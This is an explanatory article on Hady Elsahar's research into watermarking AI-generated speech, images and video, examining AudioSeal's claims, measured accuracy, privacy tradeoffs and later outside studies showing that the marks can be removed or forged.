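# Hady Elsahar's case for watermarking AI-generated media

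## The 2024 argument for marking AI-generated speech

Hady Elsahar is a research scientist at Meta who works on watermarking, which hides a signal in audio, images or video that software can detect but people do not notice. In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez et al., 2024), Elsahar and five colleagues argued for putting such a signal into AI-generated speech before it leaves the tool that made it. The paper also presents AudioSeal, a watermarking system for speech. Elsahar was one of three joint first authors, and the group came from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, the French research institute Inria and the laboratory Kyutai.

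Elsahar was still at Meta in October 2026, when *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on text watermarks, listed Elsahar's affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs. An undated directory page, The Org's *Hady Elsahar*, describes Elsahar as a staff research scientist who leads a team on content provenance and came to the subject from language research.

### A voicemail with one false second

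Suppose a company's finance director leaves a ten-second voicemail, and someone replaces the second in which the director names a sum with a clone of the same voice naming a larger one. The recording's provenance, meaning where it came from and which tools made or edited it, is now mixed, because nine seconds come from a real person and one second comes from a voice model.

A bank that receives the file can look for the splice in two ways. Passive detection looks for traces that a voice model leaves in its output and requires nothing from the company that runs the model. Watermarking requires the company to pass each piece of synthetic speech through an embedder, a neural network that adds a very quiet waveform. The bank later runs a detector, another network trained to find that waveform. (San Roman and colleagues call the embedder a generator, although it generates only the mark and no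 speech.) This is called a post-hoc watermark because the embedder works on finished audio, so a company can add one to the output of any voice model.

A zero-bit watermark shows only that a mark is present, while a multi-bit watermark also carries a message. AudioSeal's message has 16 bits, enough for 65,536 identifiers. A company could assign one to each version of its model or to each customer.

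The voicemail also shows why the authors care so much about localisation, or finding which part of a recording is marked. AudioSeal's detector gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio. The default test for a whole clip averages those scores and flags the clip if the average is above 0.5. With one marked second in ten, the average would be roughly 0.1 and the doctored voicemail would pass, though the sample-by-sample scores would still jump in the spliced second.

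Two rates measure a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of marked clips that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked clips that it flags by mistake. An opponent can lower the first by removing the mark from marked audio, or raise the second by forging the mark on audio that should not have it. Forgery would let someone discredit the nine seconds that the director really spoke.

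### The argument against passive detection

The argument is that voice tools should watermark their output because cloned voices now pass for real ones and people use them to deceive. Software that looks for flaws in synthetic speech will find fewer of them as the speech improves, but a watermark does not depend on flaws. It would let platforms find AI speech, locate it inside a longer recording and trace it to its source early enough to act.

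San Roman and colleagues rely on earlier work for their claim about realism, including voice models that can imitate a speaker from a three-second sample. They did not run a listening test to see whether clones fool people. A year later, in *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*, Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025) started from the stronger premise that neither expert listeners nor purpose-built detectors could still reliably tell AI speech from a human speaker. They state this as background to their study of AudioSeal's limits, so it shows what specialists believed in 2025 but adds no new measurement.

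An experiment backs the claim about passive detection. Elsahar and his co-authors used Voicebox, a speech model that fills in missing stretches of a recording. They took about 2,000 five-second clips of read speech, masked 30, 50 or 90 percent of each, and had Voicebox fill the gaps. A classifier trained to separate these clips from untouched recordings made no mistakes.

Then they made the comparison harder. They reduced real speech to a spectrogram, a chart of its frequencies over time, and rebuilt the sound from it with a vocoder, the component that many voice models use as their last step. The words and the voice in these re-synthesised clips are real, but the clips have been through part of the same machinery as the fakes. A classifier that had to separate them from Voicebox's output did much worse:

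| Share of the clip masked for Voicebox to fill | Classifier's accuracy | AI clips caught | Re-synthesised real clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7% | 94.2% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 17.0% |
| 30% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 19.4% |

San Roman and colleagues conclude that the perfect classifier had probably learned to detect the vocoder. This matters in practice because plenty of genuine audio goes through some kind of processing. They also note that passive detectors in general do poorly on audio that has been compressed, slowed down or covered in noise.

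They attribute the downward trend in the table to better imitations, since Voicebox has more real speech to work from when less of the clip is masked. That may be right, but a clip with 30 percent masked also contains less synthetic speech to detect, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. It also covers only one voice model at one moment, so it does not show whether detectors get worse as models improve. The statement that passive detection is "prone to fail as generative models advance" is therefore still a forecast, though a reasonable one. The premise that Faziludeen and colleagues started from suggests that others in the field had come to agree.

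AudioSeal classified every clip correctly in all of these comparisons. The test favored it because only the AI clips carried its watermark, giving the detector a deliberate signal to find, while the classifier had to rely on accidental traces. The result does establish that the watermark works just as well when both the AI clips and the others contain vocoder traces. However, a watermark detector cannot identify AI speech from a tool that adds no watermark, whereas a passive detector might.

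The last step, in which platforms catch AI speech before it spreads, is a prediction. The authors measured finding, locating and tracing on their own test clips, and no platform took part. They do illustrate how demanding the job would be. On a platform that handles a billion clips a day, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would send a million clips to human reviewers every day, and a true positive rate of 0.5 would miss half the marked clips. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 of the billion clips are marked. The detector would flag 50,000 of them along with about a million unmarked clips, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct.

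Detection speed also matters because most clips on a platform carry no mark. WavMark, an older system, was slowest on these clips because it kept searching for a message that was not there.

Elsahar told MIT Technology Review in June 2024 that AudioSeal could help against misinformation and voice-cloning scams, and that speed and localisation were critical. He said detection was 90 to 100 percent accurate. The paper's main table of audio edits supports that range with one exception, a filter that removes low frequencies, which cut accuracy to 61 percent.

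### The fake Biden call

The authors' main example of harm is a recorded phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received it on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. Gizmodo quoted the recording: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." According to WBUR (2024), the message falsely suggested that people who voted in the primary would be unable to vote in the general election.

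Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival candidate, Dean Phillips, admitted to commissioning the calls. He had paid a magician to make the recording. Fortune (2024) reported that by May, Kramer faced more than two dozen criminal charges. In September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, confirmed a $6 million penalty. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) bases the penalty on the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law about disguising where a call comes from.

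San Roman and colleagues write in their conclusion that AudioSeal would allow swift action on cases like this one "long before they spread".

The source of the recording fits the argument well. According to the headline of the Fortune report they cite for the incident, published on 27 January 2024, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs banned an account over the audio. So the fake came from a commercial service, whose owner could have marked everything it produced. A multi-bit mark could have carried the customer's identifier. But ElevenLabs acted within six days of the calls anyway, so a mark might have saved some days of tracing.

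The calls are a poor example of how watermarking could stop the spread of AI-generated speech. The message went straight to people's phones through a voice carrier, Lingo Telecom, so social media companies had no upload to scan. By the time a copy could reach one of them, the voters had already heard it. To stop the calls, the carrier would have had to run a detector on its traffic, and the watermark would have had to survive the telephone line. The paper's main robustness test covers filters, noise and compression, but not phone calls.

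### The harms the authors concede

The paper closes with an impact statement that lists several ways watermarking could do harm. Governments could use it to surveil dissidents, and companies could use it to identify whistleblowers. Someone might use it to enforce copyright on material that ordinary users make. The ability to detect AI audio could also make people more sceptical of whatever they hear, which might undermine trust in digital media. The authors still consider detectability important and call for robust security and legal frameworks to accompany it. They do not estimate how large any of these harms might be.

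The danger to dissidents and whistleblowers comes mostly from the message in a multi-bit mark. If an employee used a voice tool to disguise a recorded statement to the press, a zero-bit mark would reveal that software made the voice, which listeners may have guessed. A mark containing a customer number would let anyone who could read it and obtain the customer list find the customer's name. Tracing a fraudster works the same way. A company can limit the exposure by encoding only the model's version, but then it can't tell which customer made a fake.

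In *Provenance Without Surveillance*, Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi (2026), of Meta, warn that metadata meant to show where a file came from can also expose its maker's identity, device and way of working. They focus more on information attached to files than on signals hidden in the sound, but their description of provenance as "inherently dual-use" applies equally to a watermark that contains a customer number.

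### Would a mark stop a scam call?

In the January 2024 version of the paper, San Roman and colleagues wrote that voice cloning endangered individuals and companies "by enabling sophisticated scams" and by spreading misinformation. The June version drops that sentence and keeps the Biden call. The authors do not explain the change. They may have cut the sentence for length, since Elsahar still cited scams as a reason to use AudioSeal in the interview that month.

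Scams, however, are the weakest part of the case. A caller might clone a young woman's voice from a few seconds of online video and ring her father to ask for money. A watermark would protect him only if the caller used a tool that adds one, the mark came through the phone line intact, and someone checked the call while the father was still on it.

The caller chooses which tool to use. A post-hoc mark is added in a separate step after the speech is generated, so anyone who runs a voice model on their own computer can leave it out. San Roman and colleagues describe AudioSeal as ready for "voice synthesis APIs", which companies run on their own servers, where customers cannot skip the step. A careful deceiver has every reason to avoid such services, but some will use them anyway, as the maker of the Biden recording evidently did.

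The authors advise keeping the detector's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) confidential, because an attacker who has them can remove the mark while the audio still sounds good. If companies follow that advice, the father cannot run the detector on his own phone to check the call. His carrier would have to analyse live private calls for him, which brings back the worry about surveillance.

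These conditions multiply. To take invented figures, if half of all scam calls came from tools that add a mark, and someone checked one call in ten, a flawless detector would catch one scam in twenty. Raising the detector's accuracy from 96 to 100 percent would hardly matter while the other two numbers stayed low. The father may also take a check that found no watermark as proof that his daughter is on the line, when it means only that the caller either did not use a tool that marks its speech or removed the mark.

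The claim is stronger for fraud that passes through a platform, such as an advertisement that uses a celebrity's cloned voice to recommend an investment. The platform has the file before anyone sees it and can run a confidential detector on its own servers. Detection still depends on the fraudster having used a tool that marks its output.

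## How AudioSeal works and what its authors measured

San Roman and colleagues trained AudioSeal's embedder and detector together. The embedder's quiet waveform is as long as the original recording, and adding the two gives the marked recording:

marked audio = original audio + watermark

A louder watermark is easier to detect but also easier to hear, so the training has to find a compromise.

### Training the two networks

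The authors trained AudioSeal on 4,500 hours of speech from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings. None of it was AI-generated. Each training example lasts one second and goes through four steps:

1. The embedder adds its watermark to the clip.
2. The training software removes the watermark in places. It picks five random starting points and deals separately with the tenth of a second after each one. There is a 40 percent chance that it restores the original audio, a 20 percent chance that it inserts silence, a 20 percent chance that it inserts sound from another clip, and a 20 percent chance that it changes nothing.
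3. The software applies a common edit, such as a filter, an echo or background noise. It picks an edit more often when the detector is doing badly on it.
4. The detector scores all 16,000 samples, and the software compares the scores with a record of where the watermark remains.

The detector learns to locate a mark because the gaps make the correct score change several times within a second. If every training clip were wholly marked or wholly unmarked, the detector could give all the samples in a clip the same score and still be right.

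The comparison at the end produces a penalty, or loss, which training tries to reduce. For a marked sample, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the detector's score, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. For an unmarked sample, the same formula applies to one minus the score. The software averages the penalty over the whole clip and adjusts both networks, so the embedder also learns which waveforms survive editing.

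Other losses keep the watermark quiet. The authors introduced one that relies on auditory masking: people tend not to hear a faint sound when a louder one occupies the same frequencies at the same moment. The software cuts the speech and the watermark into matching tiles, each covering a short stretch of time and a narrow band of frequencies. For each tile it calculates:

difference = loudness of watermark − loudness of speech

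It then adds up the differences, using a function called softmax to give far more weight to the tiles where the watermark is most exposed. If the watermark is 5 decibels quieter than the speech in one tile and 20 decibels quieter in another, the first tile gets more than 99.99 percent of the weight. Training therefore lowers the watermark's volume mainly where someone might hear it, rather than where the speech already covers it.

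The optional 16-bit message enters halfway through the embedder. For each bit, the embedder has learned two lists of numbers, one for 0 and one for 1. It adds up the 16 lists that match the message's bits and feeds the sum into its processing at every moment of the clip. The detector has 16 extra outputs, one for each bit. To identify a source, the software averages these outputs over the samples the detector flagged, then picks the registered identifier that differs from the result in the fewest bits.

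### Can people hear it?

The authors compared AudioSeal with WavMark, which they considered the best existing system. Speech is 26 decibels above AudioSeal's watermark and 38 decibels above WavMark's, so AudioSeal's has about 17 times the power. The authors made it stronger deliberately, to hide as much power under the speech as they could.

At least 20 listeners rated each of 100 clips on a scale from 0 to 100. The original recordings averaged 80.5, AudioSeal's versions 77.1 and WavMark's 71.5. The paper gives margins of 6 to 7 points for the two systems, which is more than the gap between AudioSeal and either the originals or WavMark. The test supports the claim that AudioSeal's mark is hard to hear, but it does not show that AudioSeal sounds better than WavMark.

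### Detection after editing

AudioSeal made no errors in the Voicebox comparison, but the clips in it were unedited. For a tougher test, the authors took 10,000 ten-second clips, made a marked and an unmarked version of each, and applied 14 kinds of edit to both. AudioSeal had been trained on most of these edits, though usually in a milder form.

They report AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the 14 edits and the unedited clips, AudioSeal's AUC was 0.97 and WavMark's was 0.84.

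The conditions on which the two systems' accuracy differed most explain the gap:

| Edit | AudioSeal's accuracy | WavMark's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter (removes low frequencies) | 61% | 100% |
| Low-pass filter (removes high frequencies) | 99% | 50% |
| White noise | 91% | 50% |
| Playing 25% faster | 99% | 50% |
| EnCodec (compression by a neural network) | 98% | 51% |
| Pink noise | 100% | 88% |
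| Average of all conditions | 96% | 85% |

WavMark's low average comes mostly from four edits after which it detected watermarks no better than chance. The two systems performed about equally on most of the others, so a different selection of edits could have produced a quite different gap. The authors also had to adapt WavMark for detection, because its makers built it to read messages. AudioSeal still clearly withstood the edits on this list better, with fewer failures.

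AudioSeal failed badly in only one test, which used a high-pass filter to cut everything below 1,500 hertz. The filter removed much of the watermark because AudioSeal's loudness loss puts the watermark where the voice has most energy, which is mostly at lower frequencies. The high-pass filter used in training had cut only frequencies below 500 hertz. Even at the best setting, the detector caught 82 percent of the marked clips and wrongly flagged 60 percent of the unmarked ones.

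The authors reply that this filter also ruins the speech. PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, fell to 1.85 after the high-pass filter, compared with 2.93 after a low-pass filter with the same cut-off. This is a fair defence where sound quality matters, but a weaker one for a fake voicemail, which can sound bad and still work if the listener understands the words. PESQ doesn't measure whether speech can be understood.

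Every other edit left accuracy at 91 percent or more, in line with Elsahar's figure, but the table slightly overstates the accuracy a platform would get. The authors picked a separate threshold for each edit, whichever gave the best accuracy. A platform has to use one threshold for everything because it doesn't know how a clip was edited before upload.

The results carried over to other kinds of sound. Average accuracy after editing was 97 or 98 percent on AI-generated speech from Voicebox and from a translation model working in five languages. It was 95 percent on AI-generated music and sound effects.

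### Finding one second in ten

To test localisation, the authors marked a random stretch of each ten-second clip and compared it with the stretch the detector flagged. They divided the length of audio the two stretches shared by the total length they covered together. With one marked second in ten, as in the finance director's voicemail, AudioSeal scored 0.99 and WavMark 0.35.

The paper gives AudioSeal a score of 0.99 in one place and 0.802 in an appendix, for what it describes as the same setting. If the detector flags a stretch of the right length in slightly the wrong place, 0.99 means an error of about 5 milliseconds and 0.802 means about a tenth of a second. Either would be good enough to find the false sum in the voicemail, though an error of a tenth of a second could misplace the edge of a word. WavMark's 0.35 is what a detector would score if it flagged nearly three seconds around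 the one that mattered. The paper does not report how well localisation works after the audio has been edited.

WavMark's search is slow because it checks the audio in overlapping one-second windows. If the first 10 bits of a window don't match a fixed pattern, it moves forward a twentieth of a second and tries again, so it checks about 20 windows for every second of unmarked audio. AudioSeal's detector goes through the audio once.

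On a single graphics processor, with clips of one to ten seconds, AudioSeal took an average of 3 milliseconds to check an unmarked clip and WavMark took 1.7 seconds. The reported speedup was 485 times for unmarked clips and 35 times for marked ones. At those speeds, checking a billion unmarked clips a day would take about 38 such processors running continuously with AudioSeal and nearly 20,000 with WavMark. This speed is probably AudioSeal's most useful advance, because a platform that can't check every upload will miss marked clips however accurate its detector is.

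### Naming the source

The attribution results are much weaker. San Roman and colleagues marked five-second clips with 100 different messages, edited them, and tested whether the software could both detect the mark and identify the right model version. They simulated more versions by adding unused identifiers to the list. The detection threshold allowed one false positive per thousand unmarked clips.

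| Registered model versions | AudioSeal: correct | WavMark: correct | AudioSeal: wrong name among flagged clips | WavMark: wrong name among flagged clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 58.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 59.3% | 56.6% | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 54.4% | 11.8% | 4.0% |

AudioSeal attributed 59.3 percent of clips correctly, so the paper's introduction is inaccurate when it describes AudioSeal as attributing audio "almost perfectly" to one model among 1,000, even after edits. The description is closer to true for clips that the detector had already flagged, about 91 percent of which were attributed to the right model.

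Wrong attributions become more common as the list of identifiers grows, because 16-bit identifiers then tend to differ from their nearest neighbors by fewer bits. If 10,000 of the 65,536 possible messages are in use and the detector misreads one bit, the true identifier will on average tie with about two others for the closest match. With 1,000 in use, such a tie is unusual.

The authors consider overall accuracy, on which AudioSeal does better, more important than avoiding wrong names. Whether they are right depends on what the identifiers stand for. A wrong name is a nuisance for the company's engineers if each identifier is a model version, but if each is one of 10,000 customers, a company using AudioSeal would accuse the wrong person in about one flagged clip in eight, roughly three times as often as with WavMark. To trace customers, it would need a longer message or a rule against naming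 anyone when the match is poor.

### False alarms on a large platform

With only one version registered, the software cannot attribute a clip to the wrong version, so the 68.2 percent in that row is the share of marked clips that the detector caught. This is the most realistic detection figure in the paper, because it comes with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The accuracy figures for edited clips correspond to an average true positive rate of 98 percent and a false positive rate of 4 percent, and the high-pass filter causes nearly all of those false positives.

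The authors' imaginary platform, with a billion clips a day, shows how much depends on that rate. As an illustration, suppose that 1 percent of the clips, or 10 million, carry a watermark:

| Marked clips caught | False positive rate | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.1% | 9.8 million | 0.99 million | 91% |
| 98% | 4% | 9.8 million | 39.6 million | 20% |
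| 68% | 0.1% | 6.8 million | 0.99 million | 87% |

At a false positive rate of 4 percent, four in five flagged clips would have no watermark. A platform would have to choose a stricter threshold and miss more marked clips. The 68 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, since it averages over harsh edits and comes from short clips, and many uploads undergo at most ordinary compression.

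On AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, the detector wrongly flagged 0.11 percent of unmarked clips, close to the rate in the authors' example. When the authors mixed marked speech with unmarked music, the reported false positive rate rose to 3.1 percent. That result is relevant to platforms because many social media videos have music under the voice.

For systems that hide a message, the rate at which unmarked audio matches a given message by accident can be calculated rather than measured, but only if unmarked audio produces random bits, as fair coin tosses would. The authors checked this with WavMark on 10,000 genuine clips and found that its readings leaned towards 0. If each bit came out as 0 just six times in ten, a 32-bit message made only of zeros would match unmarked audio about 340 times as often as the calculation predicts. They concluded that guarantees based on this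 calculation fail in practice, which is a good reason to train a detector on unmarked audio and measure its mistakes, as they did.

### The detector has to stay secret

Some people will attack the watermark on purpose, beyond the accidental damage of ordinary edits. The authors tested how well three kinds of attacker could remove it. The first had the detector's weights. The second had only the training code and data, and built an imitation from them. The third knew nothing about the system but could collect watermarked audio from a public service.

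The attacker with the weights did by far the best, raising the detection error by around 80 percent while the speech still sounded good. The other two attackers had to damage the audio badly to raise it by 50 percent. The researchers therefore advise keeping the weights confidential, although they think companies can publish the training code and even disclose that they use watermarks.

Meta (2024) announced on 18 June that it was releasing AudioSeal's model and training code under a licence that allows commercial use. The release includes the detector's weights, a 34.7-megabyte file stored next to the embedder in Meta's *AudioSeal* repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The repository's upload history dates the detector file to 11 March, three months before the announcement. According to Meta's *AudioSeal* documentation, the permissive MIT licence has covered the weights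 since 2 April.

So if someone marks speech with the downloadable version, any attacker can obtain the detector. Forgery is easier than removal because the embedder is also public and can mark a genuine recording as readily as a synthetic one. The paper discusses forgery but reports results only for removal.

The release and the advice are compatible if companies treat the public files as a sample and use the published code to train their own private generator and detector. An attacker could then build an imitation of the detector but would not have the real one, and in the authors' tests such an attacker had to spoil the audio to remove the watermark. But the announcement does not include this advice, and a small company that wants a free watermark may well use the public files unchanged.

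### What outside experts said

In the June 2024 MIT Technology Review article that included an interview with Elsahar, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, praised AudioSeal's accuracy but called the system fragile once people have access to the detector. But if the detector were kept secret, he noted, only Meta could verify whether a clip carried the watermark.

This is the hardest problem for AudioSeal, and the paper offers no solution. A journalist with a suspicious recording would have to send it to Meta and trust the answer, even if the recording concerned Meta. If other companies trained their own private versions, the journalist would have to ask each of them. Checking with more detectors would also produce more false alarms. With 20 detectors, each wrong about one unmarked clip in a thousand, about 2 percent of unmarked clips would set off at least one, assuming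 the detectors err independently.

Claire Leibowicz, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, doubted that any watermark could withstand deliberate stripping and forgery. The AudioSeal authors' experiments support her doubt when the attacker has the detector. Against attackers without it, their results are more encouraging than her remark suggests, at least for removal. But they tested only a few attacks of their own design, and later tests by other researchers are better evidence on this point.

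According to the article, marking is also voluntary, which is one reason finding no watermark proves so little. Suppose that 2 percent of a platform's clips contain AI-generated speech and that half of those come from companies that add a mark. Even if the detector catches 98 percent of the marked clips, finding no watermark only cuts the chance that a clip contains AI-generated speech from 2 percent to about 1 percent. A positive result would be far more informative, as long as forgeries stayed rare.

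## Video and image watermarks, and later tests, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, Elsahar and three colleagues at Meta extended the approach from speech to video. *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024), with Elsahar again a joint first author, presents a watermark that is added to videos and still images after they are made. It carries a 96-bit message, compared with AudioSeal's 16 bits. Identifiers can therefore differ from one another in many more bits, so the software can misread many bits and still find the right source.

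The authors released the model, the training code and a public demo under permissive licences. They knew of no other video watermarking model that researchers could download, which made it hard to check published results.

### Marking a moving picture

Running a neural network on every frame of a high-resolution video takes a lot of computation, so Video Seal runs its embedder on one frame in four. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second needs 60 passes instead of 240. The software shrinks each chosen frame to 256 by 256 pixels, calculates a watermark, enlarges it to the original size and adds it to the frame. It then adds the same watermark to the next three frames.

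Leaving those three frames unmarked would take even less computation, but the detector (which the paper calls an extractor) averages its results across all frames, so the unmarked ones would obscure the signal. Compression and cuts would also do more damage to a mark in only a quarter of the frames. Copying the watermark can leave faint shadows, because it stays in place while the picture moves. The researchers found that longer intervals saved more time and barely affected detection, but they stopped at four frames because of the shadows.

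Compression is the other big problem, since platforms routinely compress uploaded videos. Fernandez and colleagues therefore compressed videos during training with H.264, a widely used format. Training requires calculating how a small change in the watermark would affect the detector's answer, which H.264 software does not allow. They therefore ran the real compression, then calculated the corrections as if the compression had changed nothing. This crude method worked as long as they trained on still images first. A model trained only on video read very few bits correctly. At the end, they froze the embedder and trained the detector alone, which improved the readings without making the watermark more visible.

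Their hardest test compressed each video, cropped it and changed its brightness. Video Seal's bit accuracy was 0.73, while five image watermarks they had adapted to video scored between 0.49 and 0.61, where guessing would score 0.5. They had no public video model to compare against, so the test can't show that Video Seal beats other systems designed for video. Three of the five image watermarks also did slightly better than Video Seal when compression was the only edit. Video Seal's advantage was mainly on videos that had been cropped, rotated or otherwise changed geometrically.

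A bit accuracy of 0.73 means about 70 correct bits out of 96. If unmarked videos produced random bits, one would match a given message that well about four times in a million. A match this close is good evidence that a mark is present, but it may not be enough to identify a customer. With a million registered customers, an average of about four wrong ones would match at least as closely as the right one.

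The authors acknowledge that the watermark's artifacts "may be annoying to the human eye" even when the standard quality scores are very high. They leave the system's security to future work.

### Pixel Seal and marks inside the generator

*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) addressed the visible artifacts. Most systems learn to hide a watermark by minimising a numerical difference between the marked and original images. That difference can be small even when the watermark leaves a blotch in a clear sky that a person would notice at once. Pixel Seal instead trains its embedder against a second network that classifies images as marked or original.

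Pixel Seal's message is 256 bits, longer than that of the 2024 version of Video Seal, but its bit accuracy after geometric edits to AI-generated images was higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.80. Video that had been compressed, cropped and changed in brightness remained difficult, with a bit accuracy of about 0.7.

Souček and colleagues also say that a multi-bit mark gives a reliable false positive rate without careful calibration on unmarked images. They acknowledge that this assumes unmarked images produce every message equally often. When Elsahar, Fernandez and their AudioSeal colleagues checked that assumption on real audio, it failed, though it may hold better for images.

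Many image generators work on a compact numerical version of a picture, called a latent representation, and turn it into pixels only at the end. In another project from the same group, *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2025) added the watermark to this compact version. This was 20 times faster than marking the pixels and about equally robust.

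They also trained parts of the generator to produce images that already contain the watermark. Because there is no separate marking step to skip, someone who downloads the generator would have to alter the model or remove the watermark afterwards to get unmarked images.

### Nine speech watermarks under 22 distortions

Outside researchers have tested the speech watermark, AudioSeal, much more thoroughly than its developers did. The widest test came in March 2025 from Wen, Innuganti and colleagues at the University of Hawaii and Michigan State University. In *SoK* (2025), they surveyed 22 audio watermarks and tested nine of them, including AudioSeal, against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings. They mostly measured whether the watermark's message survived, counting a bit accuracy above 0.8 as a pass, which is a stricter test than checking whether a mark is present.

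*SoK* calls all the distortions attacks, but many of them happen in ordinary use. AudioSeal passed eight of the twelve that altered the sound file directly, including noise, MP3 compression and filtering. The high-pass filter removed only frequencies below 500 hertz, so this result does not contradict AudioSeal's earlier failure at 1,500 hertz. AudioSeal failed when the researchers changed the pitch, stretched the timing, cut out part of the clip or simulated room echo. All nine systems failed the pitch test. The companion website for *SoK* gives AudioSeal a bit accuracy of 0.61 after a pitch change of one semitone and 0.51 after a modest time stretch.

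AudioSeal's bit accuracy fell to 0.59 after cutting removed a quarter of each clip. This is odd because AudioSeal repeats its message throughout a clip and was trained with parts of the audio blanked out, so the remaining audio should still contain plenty of signal. Wen and colleagues suggest that AudioSeal depends on continuous audio, which is hard to reconcile with its design.

The researchers also played marked speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it again, as someone might do to save a voicemail. AudioSeal's detector almost never found the mark, even with the microphone half a metre away. WavMark's detector found it every time at that distance but never at two and a half metres. They used only five clips per system, though a result this close to zero would probably hold up in a larger test.

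Deliberate attacks with AI voice models reduced message recovery to roughly the level of guessing for nearly every system. AudioSeal's reported bit accuracies were between 0.54 and 0.60.

Video Seal reports that retraining the detector improved readings of an unchanged watermark, so a company can sometimes improve detection after release. Wen and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic when they conclude that audio watermarks are unreliable partly because nobody can repair a mark in a file that is already in circulation. But retraining can't recover a signal that an edit has erased.

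### Ordinary software that erases the mark

The following month, researchers at Northwestern University and Adobe asked the simpler question of whether a detector could still find a mark at all. O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, tested five systems against 28 transformations, using 200 five-second clips of professionally recorded speech. They chose a new threshold for each transformation, so that the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of unmarked clips. For AudioSeal they found:

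| Change to the speech | Marked clips detected | Ordinary or deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 or Opus compression | 100% | Ordinary |
| Echo | 96% | Ordinary |
| Time stretch of up to 5% | 35% | Either |
| Speed change of up to 5% | 15% | Either |
| Pitch shift of up to one semitone | 4% | Either |
| Three neural codecs, 8 to 24 kilobits a second | 100% | Ordinary |
| Five neural codecs, 2.2 to 6.9 kilobits a second | 0–1% | Either |
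| Five vocoders | 0–47% | Probably deliberate |
| Attack using speech-cleaning software | 2–4% | Deliberate |

The results for neural codecs, which compress speech with a neural network, are the most worrying for a platform. Codecs save space by discarding details that listeners won't miss. At very low data rates, neural codecs discard even more and fill the gaps with plausible sound. AudioSeal hides its watermark in details that listeners won't miss, so these codecs replace the watermark too. A messaging service that adopted one to save bandwidth could unintentionally erase watermarks.

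The speed result conflicts with the original AudioSeal paper, which reported 99 percent accuracy on speech played 25 percent faster. O'Reilly and colleagues changed the speed by no more than 5 percent and lost most of the marks. Their false positive limit doesn't explain the gap, because 99 percent accuracy on equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips requires very few errors of either kind. The two teams may have changed the speed in different ways or used different versions of AudioSeal. Until someone repeats both tests with the same software, the 99 percent figure can't be relied on.

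These results also weaken the case for keeping the detector secret. In the AudioSeal paper's tests, attackers without the detector had to damage the speech badly to hide the watermark. O'Reilly and colleagues removed it using ready-made software and no knowledge of the watermark, and the speech still scored well for quality and intelligibility. Keeping the detector secret can't stop this attack, though it may still help against others.

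They think watermarks can still be useful, since a mark that some people can remove may catch or deter others. That seems right for careless misuse. Someone who uploads a cloned voice as an ordinary MP3 would probably leave the mark intact.

### Pushing the scores together

In November 2025, Faziludeen and colleagues from University College Cork and two other universities presented a study of only AudioSeal. Before any edits, AudioSeal perfectly separated 1,600 marked clips of recorded speech from 1,600 unmarked ones. Most of the study concerns deliberate attacks.

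One of these used a common speech-enhancement method that requires no access to AudioSeal. It lowered the average detection score for marked clips to 0.47, just below the default threshold of 0.5, without reducing measured sound quality. But with the threshold lowered to 0.147, the detector again made no mistakes.

Faziludeen and colleagues found that an attacker could also raise the detection score of genuine speech by adding a watermark made for another speaker's recording, and that the added mark remained inaudible. A platform could lower its detection threshold to catch weakened marks in AI speech, but it would then flag more genuine recordings that carry a transplanted mark. Raising the threshold would let more AI speech through. Because the scores of these two kinds of recordings overlap, Faziludeen and colleagues conclude that AudioSeal can't reliably distinguish AI speech from human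 speech.

This conclusion applies to a platform under attack from both directions. It doesn't mean AudioSeal would fail on everyday uploads, most of which nobody has tampered with. However, an attacker with the embedder, which Meta released publicly, did even better, cutting the average score of marked speech below 0.1 with little loss of quality.

### Why forgery is a different problem

Elsahar also co-wrote *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers showed that an attacker could forge a watermark from a single marked image, with a bit accuracy of 0.83 on Video Seal and 0.61 on TrustMark, another group's image watermark. They conclude that this calls the security of current post-hoc watermarks into question.

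The forgery barely worked on TrustMark. Its message has 100 bits, and random bits would match 61 or more of them about 2 percent of the time. Video Seal's 0.83 is much more serious. In the 2024 paper, photos with real marks averaged the same bit accuracy after crops, rotations and similar edits, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject many real marks on edited photos.

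Removal and forgery harm provenance in different ways. Suppose a platform holds 10,000 marked AI images. If people strip the mark from half of them, the platform misses 5,000 AI images but can still trust the marks it finds. If instead the marks stay in place and someone forges the same mark onto 10,000 genuine photographs, the detector flags 20,000 images, half of them wrongly, and its results don't show which half. A politician could then dismiss a damaging photograph as AI-generated and point to the watermark as proof. If the forged message contained a customer number, an innocent customer could get the blame.

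Souček and colleagues mention that some organisations, such as press agencies and camera makers, also use watermarks to show that photographs are real. A forger would copy such a mark onto a fake to make it look authentic.

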